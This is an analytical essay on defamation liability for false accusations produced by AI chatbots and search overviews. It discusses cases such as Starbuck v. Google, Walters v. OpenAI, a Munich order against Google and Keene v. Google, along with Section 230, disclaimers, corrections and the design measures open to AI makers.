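The best current example is the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued over 22 answers from Google's AI products that he says were false and defamatory. In nine of them, the claim was wholly or partly that others had accused him of something. According to his complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, nobody had accused him of such acts before Google's AI did. After a member of her mothers' group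 looked him up, a woman asked him whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him, so she had noticed the supposed accusers as well as the supposed acts.

In July 2026, the judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case. At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true, but he still has to prove them. Google did not argue that the answers were true, and it assumed for this request that AI output can be defamatory.

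An invented accuser may also be easier to disprove than an invented crime. Farnwick might need years of accounts to show that she never stole from the club. If the chatbot cites a newspaper article about her accusers, anyone can check whether the article exists. Once she complains, the company will find it harder to say that it could not have known about the error.

### Volokh's case against AI companies

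In March 2023, ChatGPT falsely told Volokh that a man he calls R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and it invented a Reuters quotation to support the claim. Columbia Journalism Review reports that this and similar answers led him to ask about the legal consequences. In *Large Libel Models?*, published that August, he argued that AI companies can be liable for such answers even though they warn users that the answers may contain mistakes.

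Volokh first rejects the idea that a notice works as a contract. A user who accepts the notice may give up the right to complain about bad information, but cannot give up the rights of R.R., who never agreed to it.

He then argues that a notice does not stop an answer from being a statement of fact. A newspaper that falsely called a man a child molester could not avoid liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate, or by printing a general warning on its front page. Under the repetition rule, a writer can be liable for repeating an accusation even while saying they don't believe it, so a company that admits only to possible errors should not be safer. Labeling the answers as fiction might work, but companies promote their chatbots as generally reliable sources of information.

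This argument does not establish fault. Volokh thinks a company designing a chatbot is highly unlikely to know which people the chatbot will defame. But once R.R. has shown the company that the quotation does not exist, the company knows about that falsehood. Volokh argues that if the company then takes no reasonable steps to block the claim, it is acting with actual malice. He concedes that a filter would miss some reworded versions and block some harmless answers. A private person might also win without complaining first, by proving that the company negligently designed the system.

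The law professor John Goldberg finds most of this persuasive but expects many victims to have trouble winning. In a review for Jotwell, he says that a job applicant whom an employer rejected because of a false AI answer has a strong claim. But someone who knows only that a certain question produces a false accusation may be unable to show that anyone believed the answer or acted on it, and a prominent notice could make a judge or jury more doubtful that the answer caused harm. Brian Hood decided not to sue partly because of a similar difficulty.

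A more basic objection is that Volokh's newspaper comparison leaves out what readers know about chatbots. Editors have chosen to print a newspaper's story, but nobody has checked a chatbot's answer, so a reasonable reader might treat the answer as a lead to check. Volokh replies that people use chatbots because they are increasingly reliable, and that newspaper readers also know about errors. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, many users followed wrong answers despite a hedge, which supports Volokh on how people behave. But a reasonable reader may be more careful than most real readers, and a Georgia court has accepted a version of the objection.

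The repetition cases also differ from AI answers because a gossip or an editor chooses to repeat a particular accusation, whereas an AI company has usually never heard of Farnwick before she complains. Most American claimants have to prove fault, and this difference makes that harder, but it doesn't make the accusation less damaging or the notice more effective.

Volokh considered whether the law should protect AI answers as preliminary information, much as many states protect good-faith reports of suspected child abuse. He rejected the idea because officials are expected to investigate such reports before acting on them, while users often won't treat an AI answer so cautiously.

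### Section 230

An American AI company may also argue that someone else provided the defamatory information. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An injured person can therefore usually sue the author of a defamatory post but not the website that hosts it.

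The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out both sides of the debate over whether Section 230 immunity covers AI output. Supporters of immunity argue that a chatbot, much like a search engine, only processes text written by others in response to a user's prompt. In an earlier case, a man sued Google over a search result that he said falsely suggested he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. Google had shortened and reformatted text from other sources, and a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim because those changes did not materially contribute to the alleged defamation.

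Opponents answer that a language model writes sentences nobody else has written. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, Volokh compares the model to a blogger who takes each word from a different web page and arranges the words into a libel, and who is still responsible for the result. He adds that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue, because an accusation the model invented has no other author.

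This seems the better reading for invented accusations. The search result in the earlier case arranged other people's words misleadingly, but the overview about MacIsaac contained a new sentence that falsely attributed another man's convictions to him. The companies' argument is stronger when a model accurately summarises a web page. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) place AI products on a spectrum from retrieving text, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to creating it. Volokh accepts that an accurate summary may be immune. An AI company might therefore escape liability for summarising an existing false rumour that a newspaper could not safely print.

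Whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content remains contested. Reason called the question "hotly debated" in early 2026, while the summary of a July discussion by Volokh and Bambauer (2026) states that the statute gives such content no protection. Google listed Section 230 among its defences against Wolf River Electric but did not rely on it when asking the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case. A proposal published by the James Madison Institute (2025) would treat AI companies as content providers only under certain conditions, including actual harm and the company's failure to act within a reasonable time after a complaint.

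Even a company that Section 230 protects may now have to spend longer in court. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in a social media case that the statute is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, objects that the statute's main benefit was to end baseless cases as early as possible.

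### Users who repost an answer

The repetition rule applies to a user who reposts an AI accusation. In England, the user would have to prove the accusation true or establish another defence, and adding "ChatGPT told me" would help no more than adding "I have been told".

American users may be better protected because Section 230 covers users as well as online services. In 2003, a federal appeals court applied it to a man who had put somebody else's accusation in his email newsletter. California's highest court reached a similar result in 2006 for a woman who had reposted an email. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow these decisions. If a court does follow them, a user who copies an AI answer word for word could be immune if the AI company counts as the provider of the answer, which is also the argument for holding the company liable.

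That protection probably ends when users write their own version. The Reddit commenter who passed on the false claim about Wolf River wrote a new sentence and could be responsible for it even if the idea came from Google. A user who prompts a chatbot to write an accusation may also have helped create it. Section 230 covers only online publication, so it would not protect someone who printed the answer in a newsletter or read it aloud at a council meeting.

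Where Section 230 does not apply, a user who saw the notice "AI can make mistakes" under the answer and reposted a serious accusation without checking it will find it harder to deny negligence.

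## General disclaimers in court

When somebody sues over a false AI answer, the company behind it usually points to its general disclaimer. It may argue that the answer defamed nobody, because a reader who had seen "AI can make mistakes" would not have taken the accusation as fact. It may also argue that it was not at fault, because it took care by warning its readers. A court can accept either argument without accepting the other.

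Four courts have dealt with such arguments, at different stages of a case.

| Case | Who sued | Stage | How the court treated the notice or the chance to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | A radio host | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence | Counted the notices in OpenAI's favour on meaning and on fault |
| Munich Regional Court, May 2026 | Two publishing companies | Interim order against Google | Held that users' chance to check did not excuse Google |
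| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, July 2026 | An activist | Google's request to dismiss refused | Declined to consider the notices without evidence |
| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois, September 2026 | An author | Google's request to dismiss partly refused | Treated the presence of a notice as a disputed fact |

These are early decisions in a growing field. Eugene Volokh counts at least nine such claims in American courts in *Large Libel Models*, a series of posts on Reason's website.

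### What one journalist read about Mark Walters

On 3 May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights organisation, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and edited a gun-rights news site, wanted a summary of the complaint. He already had a copy and had seen a press release about it. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly, and then started a new conversation in which he pasted only a link to the complaint.

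ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl entered the link again and got a summary of a nonexistent lawsuit about embezzlement from the foundation. On the next attempt, ChatGPT falsely named Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's, as the defendant and as the foundation's treasurer, a post he had never held. The answer used an attribution hedge, presenting the embezzlement as an allegation in a lawsuit, but the model had invented the lawsuit too.

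OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists several notices that Riehl had already seen. One appeared when users signed up or logged in. The terms of use, which he had accepted twice, told users to evaluate the accuracy of any output. A line under the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." He also knew from experience that the system sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers.

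Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked ChatGPT for news reports, it answered that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called the foundation's founder, who told him that the story was made up. This took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the claim. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts word for word but could not reproduce the error.

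### Three reasons why Walters lost

Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him on three grounds. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the grounds as independent, so OpenAI would have won on any one of them.

The judge held that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have taken the output as "actual facts" about Walters. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she relied on the general disclaimers and on ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and that its knowledge had a cutoff date. Those replies were much more useful than a general disclaimer because they gave Riehl a reason to doubt this particular summary. The judge also held that the output carried no defamatory meaning because Riehl, its only reader, did not believe it.

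The judge found that Walters had not proved negligence. He had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The judge counted the warnings as further evidence of care. Walters argued that releasing a system known to invent things was negligent in itself, but the judge replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. She also found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights and therefore had to prove actual malice, a higher standard that he could not meet because he had failed to prove negligence.

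The notices played no part in the ruling on damages. Walters had testified that the answer did him no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

The holding on meaning depends heavily on what Riehl knew. He had the real complaint in front of him and knew that Walters had never managed the foundation's money. A promoter who looks up an unfamiliar fiddler has no such document or knowledge, so the notices would be the only reason to disbelieve the output. The Georgia court did not have to decide whether notices alone would be enough.

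The evidence about Riehl's beliefs was also more mixed than the ruling suggests. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes Riehl's testimony that the answers were "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl did not believe that ChatGPT lacked internet access, because its later answers implied that it had read the document. His business partner also thought the accusation could be true. OpenAI cites other testimony that Riehl recognised at once that the answers were wrong.

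Both accounts can be accurate. Riehl could see that ChatGPT had misdescribed his document and still wonder whether it had found a different lawsuit against Walters. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that Riehl once suspected this, but argues that no reasonable user would have. If Riehl suspected his friend for a while, the notices failed to prevent suspicion even in an experienced user who knew the accused personally. The phone call to the foundation's founder settled the matter.

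*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the lawsuit so weak that it offers only limited lessons. It adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, such lawsuits are pointless from the start. That would be a large conclusion to draw from a trial court ruling that other courts are free to reject, in a case with one sceptical reader and no damage.

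### The Munich order against Google

The German case began with a search for a publisher's name and the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the AI Overview began with "Yes", falsely stated that the company was known for dubious business practices, and listed the supposed signs of a scam. The model had confused two Munich publishers with other companies. UTS (2026) reports that the warning behind the overview concerned a different firm, and that these publishers produce books and magazines about subjects such as technology and history.

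The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop. When Google did not respond adequately, they asked the Munich Regional Court for an interim order, which the court granted on 28 May 2026. The court's reported reasoning does not refer to any particular reader, whereas the Georgia case depended entirely on one.

Google relied on German case law that makes search engines liable for other people's content only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the suspicious companies. Google's system had made that connection, and only Google controlled the system. The court added that the protection exists because people could hardly use the internet without search engines, while they can easily do without an AI summary above the results.

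Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI-generated information blindly and can check the links, a defence close to a general disclaimer. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes the court's answer that a chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. The judges compared the overview to a teaser on a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a teaser that readers can understand by itself, even if the full article inside would correct the impression.

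The court also observed that the defence would undermine the product, since overviews would lose much of their benefit if people generally regarded them as unreliable.

It is less clear whether a notice accompanied this overview. Vetrugno writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that an overview of this kind "carries no visible warning of unreliability". The passage that The Decoder quotes is about the overview's wording, which did not mention possible errors or other interpretations, and it does not rule out a small standing notice nearby. The court therefore did not clearly decide what effect a prominent notice would have had. Its reasoning suggests that one would have helped little, because a notice is mostly advice to check, and the court had already held that the chance to check was no excuse.

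The order is interim, and the court relied on sworn statements from the publishers rather than a full trial. It prohibits Google from repeating the claims but awards no compensation. The plaintiffs are also companies, so the ruling does not directly settle what a private person could claim, although the argument about checking does not depend on who is accused. On 11 June 2026, Google said that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final".

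Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. Vetrugno cites a September 2025 ruling in Hamburg that applied personality rights law to a chatbot's fabrication, and a May 2026 ruling by a higher court in Hamm that applied unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle how far companies in Germany are liable for what their systems write.

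Google had stopped displaying the false texts before the Munich court ruled, but it had not given a binding promise to pay a penalty if they returned. The court saw a continuing risk because nothing prevented the system from generating the same claims again.

### Starbuck: a notice outside the record

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the Delaware case over 22 answers from Google's AI products, Google asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit before either side had gathered evidence. It argued that, because of its disclaimers, no reasonable reader would have relied on the answers, and that the disclaimers also showed it had not acted with actual malice.

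In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Robby Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimer, and Google had not submitted one as an exhibit. Google asked the judge to accept the existence and wording of its disclaimers without proof. Adams (2026) refused because she could not tell how prominent the disclaimers had been, what they said, or whether the people who read the false answers about Starbuck had seen them.

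Google also relied on the Georgia ruling. Judge Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had examined the circumstances of one conversation in detail after both sides had collected evidence, which nobody had yet done in Delaware. She rejected the other half of the Georgia reasoning outright, because Delaware law does not require a claimant to prove that a recipient believed the accusation, only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory.

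This difference could decide many cases. Suppose an AI falsely tells 100 people that Odile Farnwick, a fictional treasurer, stole from her rowing club, and a notice leads 60 of them to disbelieve it. Under the Georgia approach, Farnwick would have to find one of the other 40 and show what that reader believed. In Delaware, she could rely on any of the 100, provided an ordinary reader would have understood the answer as an accusation of theft. The notice could still affect what an ordinary reader would understand, but one reader's scepticism would not defeat her claim.

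At least two people who read the accusations approached Starbuck. One asked whether an accusation was true, and the other said they believed Google's false statement that he had taken part in the US Capitol riot in January 2021. Judge Adams took their decision to approach him as a sign that neither had dismissed the claims at once. Starbuck may have trouble identifying them later in the case, as his own lawyer acknowledged.

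The complaint relies on a much weaker source for the size of the audience. Starbuck says Google's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot can invent a figure about its audience as easily as it can invent a criminal record. Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse its AI of constant falsehood and then ask the court to believe this answer. The judge kept the allegation in the case because at this stage she only had to decide whether it was possible.

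Google disputed whether Starbuck had adequately alleged that anyone read the outputs, that it acted with actual malice, and that the outputs damaged him. It did not argue that the outputs stating only that he "had been accused of" something were less harmful than the others. Judge Adams accepted Starbuck's fear that somebody might attack him or his family as a sufficient allegation of damage for now. The ruling only lets the case continue, and Google can raise the disclaimers again once there is evidence about them.

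### Keene: true and false claims in one answer

James Keene is suing Google over the false statement that he was serving a life sentence. He does have a drug conviction from the 1990s, and a television series dramatised how he later helped the FBI from inside prison. According to his complaint, Google's overviews also included the false statement that the life sentence was for murder.

A notice that AI "may include mistakes" is particularly unhelpful with such an answer, because a careful reader who looks up Keene's past will find that he did go to prison, and may then trust the rest of it. Later overviews had a similar problem. One from July 2026 called him a "drug/gun dealer", but Keene says he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons offence.

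Google argued that its disclaimers would have kept ordinary users from believing that its AI overviews conveyed facts, Mealey's reported in January (*Google*, 2026). Google also called the overviews starting points for research, according to Bot Mutiny. In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. He treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a factual dispute that he could not resolve on a motion to dismiss.

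It is harder to establish what disclaimer a reader saw with an AI search overview than with a chatbot. Riehl's ChatGPT conversation left a log and screenshots of the disclaimer under the text box. An overview can change from one search to the next, and its disclaimer may be hidden behind a button, as it allegedly was for readers of the false claims about Wolf River Electric. A company that relies on its disclaimer may have to prove what was on a particular screen months earlier.

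Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. It alleges that false statements continued into late September and names people who he says saw the same or similar results. Google had not yet replied when Bot Mutiny reported on the filing the next day.

### Would a warned reader take the answer as fact?

Context affects what words mean, which is why nobody takes every line of a satire literally, and companies can fairly ask courts to consider a disclaimer as part of that context. OpenAI cited decisions in which cautious wording had kept a statement from being defamatory, including one about a text full of phrases such as "could" and "we do not know". On this view, someone who has read that ChatGPT invents things treats its answer as a draft or a lead.

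Walters's lawyers had a good reply to these precedents. They said the publishers in those cases had expressed opinions, predictions or general advice. ChatGPT presented its claims about Walters as fact, and its warnings were generic. Even if the precedents protect a writer who says "Farnwick may have taken the money, but we do not know", they give much less support to a writer who puts "Farnwick took the money" above a line about possible mistakes.

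The lawyers also cited a Georgia decision about a novel, which held that calling a book fiction is not conclusive because a reader might still reasonably take a passage as describing a real person. By the same reasoning, a notice that some unspecified answers may be wrong should not be conclusive either.

Disclaimers are also weak because a reader can take one entirely seriously and still believe the accusation. The Decoder cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that Google's AI Overviews were right 91% of the time. A reader who knows only this figure should think that a given overview is probably right, and the notice "may include mistakes" is consistent with that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* argues that a statement can be legally defamatory even if its readers know it might be wrong.

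Google could answer that 91% is an average over all kinds of questions. Overviews may be much less accurate about the alleged crimes of little-known people, and a sensible reader would allow for that. But the notice does not mention that accuracy may be lower for such claims.

The argument also weakens as the systems improve. The same article quotes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find a model reliable on familiar subjects start to trust it on others. Riehl used GPT-3.5, which could not read the web and gave contradictory answers about whether it could. A reader in late 2026 sees a fluent answer with links from a system that has probably been right many times before.

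Companies also tell the public something different from what they tell the courts. Google responded to the Munich ruling by saying that it invests heavily so that "the overwhelming majority" of overviews provide accurate information. Walters's lawyers made a similar point about ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered as a research tool. A company that persuades people to rely on its product cannot easily argue that a reasonable person would not have relied on it.

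The companies' argument has some merit, because a source can be useful without being trustworthy. Riehl used ChatGPT to draft articles while knowing that it made things up, much as a reporter uses an anonymous tip. Anyone who uses a chatbot this way is less likely to take an accusation as fact. But people also use the same products for quick answers, and an overview that opens with "Yes" is plainly meant to supply one. The reasonable-reader argument is more convincing for a long drafting session with an experienced user than for a summary at the top of a search page.

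### A notice as evidence of care, or of knowledge

The same notice can help either side on the question of fault. OpenAI presented its warnings as part of a serious effort to limit errors, and the Georgia court agreed. Walters's lawyers argued that the warnings were an admission. They called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not" and tells the story anyway. They added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

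The admission did not prove everything Walters needed to prove. If 1% of a system's million answers about people contain a false accusation, its maker can predict about 10,000 false accusations without knowing which answers contain them. A public figure has to prove that the people responsible for a statement acted with actual malice, and OpenAI argued that none of its employees had seen the answer about Walters. His lawyers objected that this argument would let a company escape liability simply because a machine publishes without human review.

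A warning under a chatbot's answer is better evidence of care toward users than toward Farnwick. A warning on a ladder reaches the person at risk, who can decide to be careful, but the chatbot's warning goes to the reader, and the person accused may never see it and can do nothing in response.

AEI (2025) considers the Georgia ruling's incentives sound because the ruling encourages companies both to warn users and to work on reducing errors. But a company can add a warning in an afternoon, while making a model more accurate can take years of research. If courts gave much credit for the warning alone, companies would have less reason to do that research. The Georgia judge did not go that far, since she relied mainly on unrebutted testimony about OpenAI's technical work. Eric Goldman's blog raises a different concern about the effect of that testimony, which is that a market leader more or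 less sets the industry standard and will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

As Volokh argued, a specific complaint changes the legal position. Walters never complained to OpenAI before he sued. Starbuck publicly alerted Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to it on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 disputed answers dates from 14 August. Judge Adams had not seen the letters and did not know whether they identified the same claims. She found it possible that they did and that the responsible staff then took no action.

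Keene says that he complained twice in the last week of May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately but did not correct the problem. If he can prove this, a notice will not help Google much on that point, because it warns readers that unknown errors may exist, and Google would have known about this one.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately designed its AI to defame him. The evidence so far is another statement by the AI about itself, which deserves as little trust as its figure for the number of users. But Judge Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer would affect a claim of intentional falsehood. A notice about accidental mistakes would not seem to be a defense to that claim.

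### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the duty of accuracy

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely described him as a convicted murderer and included correct details about his family and home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

A defamation claim would have been difficult for him because he had typed the question himself and, like Brian Hood, would have had to show that the accusation had reached someone else. The complaint relies instead on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which also applies in Norway. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data.

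noyb argues that a disclaimer cannot satisfy this duty, because a warning that data may be false does not make them accurate. A taskforce of European data protection authorities had taken much the same view in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT. It considered warnings useful for preventing misunderstandings but insufficient for compliance with the accuracy rule.

Under this approach, it does not matter whether a reasonable reader would have believed the answer, because the duty concerns the data, not their effect on readers. The Munich publishers could not have used it, because the regulation protects only human beings. However, the law requires only reasonable steps, and OpenAI can argue that a model that predicts words does not store a false fact about Holmen that anyone could look up and correct. Newer versions of ChatGPT, which can search the web, had also stopped giving the false answer by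 the time noyb complained.

noyb replied that the false information might still be part of the model even if users no longer saw it. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it stops producing such results, and to impose a fine.

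## What makers can do besides hedging

The makers of AI systems can do more than warn readers, but most of their other measures also affect accusations that are true.

| Measure | If the accusation is false | If the accusation is true |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | The reader doesn't get it from this system. | The reader has to find it elsewhere. |
| Searching and linking to a record | An empty search should stop the claim, but the search may find a record about somebody else. | The reader can confirm it, if the record is online. |
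| Stating the source and the stage of the case | There is no case to describe, though a model may invent one. | The reader learns who made the accusation and whether a court has ruled. |
| Saying that no record was found | The answer is accurate and mildly reassuring. | The answer misleads if the record is offline. |
| Blocking the name | The claim disappears, along with everything else about people of that name. | The same happens. |
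| Correcting after notice | The claim stays up until somebody complains. | A dishonest complaint may remove it. |

Declining and blocking stop true accusations as well as false ones. Searching can separate the two before anybody is hurt, so it matters a lot how well searching works.

### Two rewritings of the Farnwick accusation

The accusation in the opening section was "Odile Farnwick stole from the rowing club." If prosecutors have charged her, a chatbot could instead write: "On 3 March 2026, prosecutors charged Odile Farnwick, the rowing club's treasurer, with stealing £2,000, according to the court's list of hearings. She denies it, and the trial has not begun."

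This version tells the reader who accuses her, of what, and how far the case has got, and anyone can check it against the court's list. But it will go out of date, and after an acquittal it would mislead anyone who didn't look at the date. It also includes more details that a model could invent. If there is no charge, this is the most harmful wording of all because, as experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest, details make people more confident in an answer whether or not it is right.

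A refusal might read, "I can't answer questions about whether a private individual has committed a crime." It contains no accusation for anyone to believe or repeat. But a club member deciding whether to re-elect Farnwick would not learn about a public criminal charge.

A refusal can also hint at guilt if the system refuses selectively. Suppose 1% of club treasurers have faced an accusation, and the system refuses to answer questions about 90% of them and 10% of the others. A user who gets a refusal about Farnwick should then raise their estimate of the chance that Farnwick has faced an accusation from 1% to about 8%. A system that refuses for every private person avoids this problem, but it withholds more information.

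If the system searched and found nothing, it can write, "I found no court record or news report accusing Odile Farnwick of a crime." Suppose 1% of treasurers have a conviction and the search would find 60% of those convictions. An empty search then lowers the chance that she has one to about 0.4%, which is useful to someone who already suspects her. But the sentence could hurt her if the user only asked who runs the club, since even headlines that denied an accusation left readers thinking worse of the person. The system should therefore include it only when the question raises the accusation.

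Many such questions assume something false, as the search "wolf river electric lawsuit" did. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### Whether the links support the answer

A link helps the accused if the linked page is accurate and about the right person, or if the reader opens it and notices that it is inaccurate or about someone else, but neither happens reliably.

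In 2023, the computer scientists Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four AI search engines against the pages they cited. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Newer systems still have this problem. In the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 test of news assistants, 31% of the answers had a significant problem with their sources.

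Readers usually don't open the links. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link for about a third of the answers. The rate for serious accusations could be higher than Pew's figure, which includes many trivial searches, but it would be unwise to count on most readers checking.

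Makers could do some of the checking themselves before the answer appears. In the Wolf River case, Google's own search engine had marked the Attorney General's press release with "Missing: wolf river". A program that named a defendant only if the name appeared on the linked page would not have falsely claimed that the press release concerned Wolf River.

That check would not have protected Ashley MacIsaac, because his surname appeared on pages about the convicted man. A system would need a second match, such as a full first name, an age or a hometown.

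Stricter matching also loses some true accusations. Suppose a system would otherwise make 1,000 accusations, 900 of them true, but must now find a record with two matching identifiers before making each one. If it finds such a record for 70% of the true accusations and, by mistake, for 3% of the false ones, it would make 630 true accusations and 3 false ones. A system that always declined would make none, and a system that hedged everything would make all 1,000, including the 100 false ones.

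These rates are invented, but they show why a record check is attractive. However, the 270 true accusations it loses are a skewed sample. Many would concern people who have never been prosecuted, some of them because they are rich or well connected.

### David Mayer and other blocked names

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it soon removed the block.

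Some users suspected that the block was connected to a theatre historian named David Mayer, who had spent years dealing with confusion because a wanted man had used that name as an alias. Nobody has shown that it was. The block affected everyone named David Mayer, including any who wanted help with a job application.

A few other names triggered the same error, including that of Brian Hood, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a criminal. The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but it also kept users from learning that Hood had helped expose the bribery, so a correct answer would have served him better.

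Even if a name is blocked, a model can still make a false claim about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" without writing his name. Someone could also stop a chatbot from summarising a web page by putting a blocked name on it. A block is best justified as an emergency measure for the days between a complaint and a proper correction.

### How much a correction repairs

Removing a false answer protects future readers, but people who have already read it still think worse of the accused unless somebody tells them it was wrong. In three experiments with about 300 Americans each, Mickelberg and colleagues tested how well such corrections work.

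Participants read 27 statements about a fictitious man called John, most of them dull. The thirteenth described something bad he had done, and a later one supported it. For example, participants read that John had kicked his dog in the head, and later that he and his wife had taken the dog to have its head injury treated. For some participants, the nineteenth statement plainly retracted the claim that John had done the bad thing. A comparison group read a neutral statement instead of the bad one. Everyone then rated John's likeability on a seven-point scale.

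| What John was said to have done | Likeability lost without a retraction | Loss remaining after the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Kicked his dog in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | none |

Only the dog experiment found a statistically reliable lasting effect. But the retraction repaired about 80% of the loss in both of the first two experiments, so the effect may have been easier to detect in the dog experiment because the act was worse and the unrepaired fifth of the loss was larger. The researchers suggest that a very small lasting effect may exist, and their further tests could not rule it out. The other two experiments therefore don't show that a retraction restores a reputation completely.

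This is still much better than hedging did in the Berlin experiments, where hedged gossip made its targets seem as unlikeable as gossip stated as fact. A retraction is also stronger than the "disputed" tag, which left readers to decide who was right.

The conditions were unusually favourable to the correction, though. Every participant in the retraction groups saw it within minutes of the claim, and most remembered the statements well. John was also a stranger, so nobody already had an opinion of him. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the political scientist Emily Thorson, in which a false allegation about a fictional politician's donor continued to hurt the politician after a correction, but only among supporters of the other party. They also cite research in which a mistaken psychiatric diagnosis continued to affect how people judged a patient. A correction may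 therefore work less well for someone readers already dislike, or who belongs to a group they distrust.

The main difficulty with corrections is reaching the people who read the accusation. If a correction repairs 80% of the damage but only one reader in five sees it, it undoes 16% of the total. When Google changes an overview without notice, almost no readers may see a correction. The false overview about MacIsaac disappeared within days, but the First Nation learned that it was wrong because he contested it.

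A chatbot company that stores its users' conversations could search them for the false claim and send a correction to the accounts that received it. Newspapers cannot do this, because they don't know who read the article. The search would intrude on users' privacy. The correction would also remind some people of an accusation they had forgotten, so the person accused should have a say in whether it goes out.

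The correction must also last, which was a concern behind the Munich order. Google's overviews about Wolf River gave several versions of the same false claim, and removing one version left the others.

### Removal requests from people with something to hide

A company that corrects false answers on request will also get requests from people who want true ones removed. For years, reputation firms have tried to suppress accurate newspaper stories. In 2023, journalists working with the non-profit Forbidden Stories reported that a Spanish firm, Eliminalia, had used false copyright complaints to get unwelcome articles removed from search results. Its clients included people with criminal convictions.

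An AI company has little reason to resist such requests. If it ignores a valid complaint, the accused person can sue, but if it removes a true statement, the readers who miss out will probably never know. The cheapest policy is to remove whatever anyone complains about. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026), a commentator on search marketing, predicts a similar effect from the Munich order: answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. If that happens, some honest firms would also lose out. Wolf River, for example, would have escaped the false claim but might also have disappeared from answers to people looking for a solar installer.

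Companies can limit abusive complaints by asking complainants to identify the false statement and explain what is wrong with it. Whether a complaint was specific enough can still end up in court, as it did with Starbuck's letters to Google. A public log of removals would let journalists look for patterns, though it would have to leave out the accusations.

### What the makers' published rules ask for

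OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was the most specific about accusations. It gave "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake that social media could amplify. It listed expressing uncertainty as one of several remedies, along with avoiding factual errors and giving users the information to make their own decisions.

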